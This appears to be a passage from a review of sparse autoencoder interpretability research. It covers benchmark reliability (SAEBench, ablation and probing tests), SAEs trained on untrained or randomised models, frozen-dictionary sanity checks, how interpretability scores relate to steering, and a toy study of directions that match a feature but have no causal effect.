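Choosing an L0 involves a similar conflict. A lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher one reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise. Larger dictionaries had better interpretability scores but more absorption, as we would expect if the score can't detect absorption.

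The results also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may not represent professions and similar concepts well enough for these tests.

### How reliable the scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, whose author also worked on SAEBench, checks six of the SAEBench tests. It first runs each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Automated interpretability was fairly repeatable, and a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. Targeted probe perturbation was much noisier. With 50 latents removed, its average score was 0.094, and only differences above 0.083 would be reliable.

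The second check compares SAEs at different stages of training. With 500 latents removed, scores on both ablation tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With only ten latents removed, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of four SAEs.

The third check uses artificial data with known features. On this data, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the scores correlated at −0.64 with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true features. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. But with 16 latents per classifier, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so the test could no longer distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

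The paper advises against using either ablation test. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since these tests account for two of their five first places. It also weakens Nelson and colleagues' tentative evidence that better conditioning helps in practice, which came from the same two tests. Sparse probing remains the most trustworthy test, especially in a newer version with 113 data sets instead of five.

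The third check can't test automated interpretability, because artificial activations have no text for a judge to read. Automated interpretability also failed to distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished them, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, which may be one reason researchers keep trying to reduce it.

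### SAEs on untrained models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is a retitled version of the paper mentioned earlier. In it, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of these models. They then scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing.

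On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but on the smallest, the randomised versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave every token in the trained model a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random models do so well. In a model with fixed random weights, the word "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector. An SAE can find a latent for that vector, which a judge can easily describe. Random layers also don't destroy the sparse structure of their input. If $x=Dz$ is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same coefficients but different directions. In toy experiments, data became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a small random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more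 in real models.

Another measure did separate trained models from randomised ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is zero if only one token activates the latent and grows as the activity spreads. In trained models the entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way. They stress that SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but that the average interpretability score isn't enough to show this.

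Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with more of their tests. SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly higher than those on the random model on automated interpretability, but much higher on sparse probing. Part of that gap comes from the models themselves, because a probe on the whole activation reached 94 percent on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one. But the SAEs on the random model did no better than probes on the raw activations, and sometimes did worse. Tests with labelled concepts can therefore detect learning that doesn't show up in the descriptions.

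### Random dictionaries on a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the language model unchanged and randomises part of the SAE instead. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and the frozen-encoder version does the same with its encoder weights. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

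The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test. With 160 active latents, a soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary one. The latents of a soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5, since half of the test texts activated the latent. The soft-frozen version's RAVEL scores were as good as or better than those of the ordinary SAE.

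However, a soft-frozen dictionary is far from random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines the interpretability score, is not restricted.

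The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse on most measures. They explained only about 60 percent of the variance. The frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Only their single-latent probing scores were close to those of the ordinary SAE. At an L0 of 225, the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder 0.65. The researchers suggest that this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

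They present these results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose that any new kind of SAE should clearly beat the frozen versions before anyone credits it with finding real features.

### Are sparse codes easier to read than neurons?

Researchers first used SAEs because individual neurons respond to unrelated things. Karvonen and colleagues scored the interpretability of Gemma Scope SAE latents, the model's own neurons, its principal components, and single entries of the activation. The SAE latents were significantly easier to interpret than the other three. The researchers sampled the latents at random rather than picking the best ones, so the objection about lucky matches doesn't apply to this comparison.

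The SAEs also beat single activation entries on sparse probing, where the entries scored 0.65. This is weaker evidence, because the SAE has many more units to choose from.

SAE latents were much easier to interpret than activation entries even on the untrained Pythia-1B. So part of the improvement comes from describing text-dependent activations sparsely, whether or not the model has learned anything. This supports using sparse objectives to get readable units, but it doesn't show that the model computes with those units.

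Readable latents also may not be the best tool for a given task. The benchmark audit cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression, even with scarce or mislabelled data. It also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that steering with SAEs was less effective than prompting the model. These studies compare SAEs with methods that use labels or instructions. An SAE could do worse in these comparisons and still help a researcher who doesn't know which concepts to look for.

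### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five objectives and six values of L0. For each SAE, they took the average interpretability score from SAEBench and steered the model with 100 latents. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

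The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65 percent of the time.

| SAEs compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.39 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.36 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 |
| Gated | −0.20 |
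| L0 about 50 | 0.54 |
| L0 about 80 | 0.35 |
| L0 about 160 | 0.18 |
| L0 about 320 | 0.18 |
| L0 about 520 | −0.22 |
| L0 about 820 | −0.05 |

Each row includes only 15 or 18 SAEs, so the individual values are uncertain. Averaged over the six L0 groups, the correlation was 0.17, and its interval included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore come from L0 affecting both scores. Among the sparsest SAEs, though, interpretability correlated with better steering.

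Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much raising their coefficients changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 53 percent over the best earlier selection method. For the selected latents, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability was about zero and sometimes negative. Some weakening would be expected, because choosing only effective latents may leave smaller differences between SAEs. They limit their conclusion to automated interpretability scores and this steering test.

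A weak link between the two scores makes sense because they depend on different parts of the autoencoder. Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the activation, while the description is based on when the encoder activates the latent. Training connects the encoder and decoder through the reconstruction error, but a latent can still score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### When a matching direction does nothing

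Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found extreme cases of this mismatch in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network drops the ten least important features and represents the other 22 well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to it.

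| SAE | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK | 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK | 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

For both objectives, the SAEs with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. Only 1.6 of the 32 features are present on average, so larger numbers of active latents allow many wrong decompositions. With about four active latents, TopK had lower error than L1 and recovered more features.

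Bal then tested each matching latent by switching it off and, separately, steering with it, and tracked the effect on the network's output. In a well-trained SAE, two of 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a deliberately poor one. Some of these latents had directions that matched their feature almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

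Opposite directions explain some of these cases. If the network stores French text along $v$ and a mention of a dog along $-v$, a latent along $v$ has an absolute cosine similarity of 1 with both. But a ReLU encoder activates the latent only for French, so switching it off has no effect on a text about dogs, while steering along it with a negative sign still adds the dog feature. Bal found five pairs of features where steering worked and switching off the latent had no effect. In the poor SAE, other latents failed because their activations were never among the $k$ largest.

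The first problem comes partly from ignoring the sign when matching. Under a signed comparison, the latent along $v$ would not match dogs, and the SAE may have another latent along $-v$. But ignoring the sign is common, and SynthSAEBench also matches directions by absolute cosine similarity.

Bal describes his toy numbers as a calibration for an easy case. He also looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small and found matching directions for seven, one of which was inactive. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matching directions are inactive. A few directions were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a nearest match in a real model can mean very little.

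### Whether geometry predicts interpretability

We don't yet have direct evidence on whether more even or less coherent dictionaries are easier to interpret. Borobia and colleagues measured evenness but did not score interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues recorded the largest cosine similarities between latents and scored the latents' interpretability, but did not report whether the two were related. The comparison would take little work, since leverages require only the decoders and SAEBench comes with more than 200 scored SAEs. It would have to hold L0 and dictionary size fixed, because both affect the interpretability score.

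The frozen decoders give no sign that evenness helps, though the evidence is indirect. Directions drawn uniformly at random are almost perfectly even, but SAEs with frozen random directions were no better than ordinary ones at probing and worse at causal editing. This isn't a clean test, because freezing the directions also means they aren't trained, and the researchers drew some of them to follow the spread of the activations, which makes them less even.

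*Sanity Checks* also reports that the directions in ordinary SAEs stayed close to their random starting points during training. If that is common, the directions in many trained dictionaries could be spread almost evenly because they started that way.
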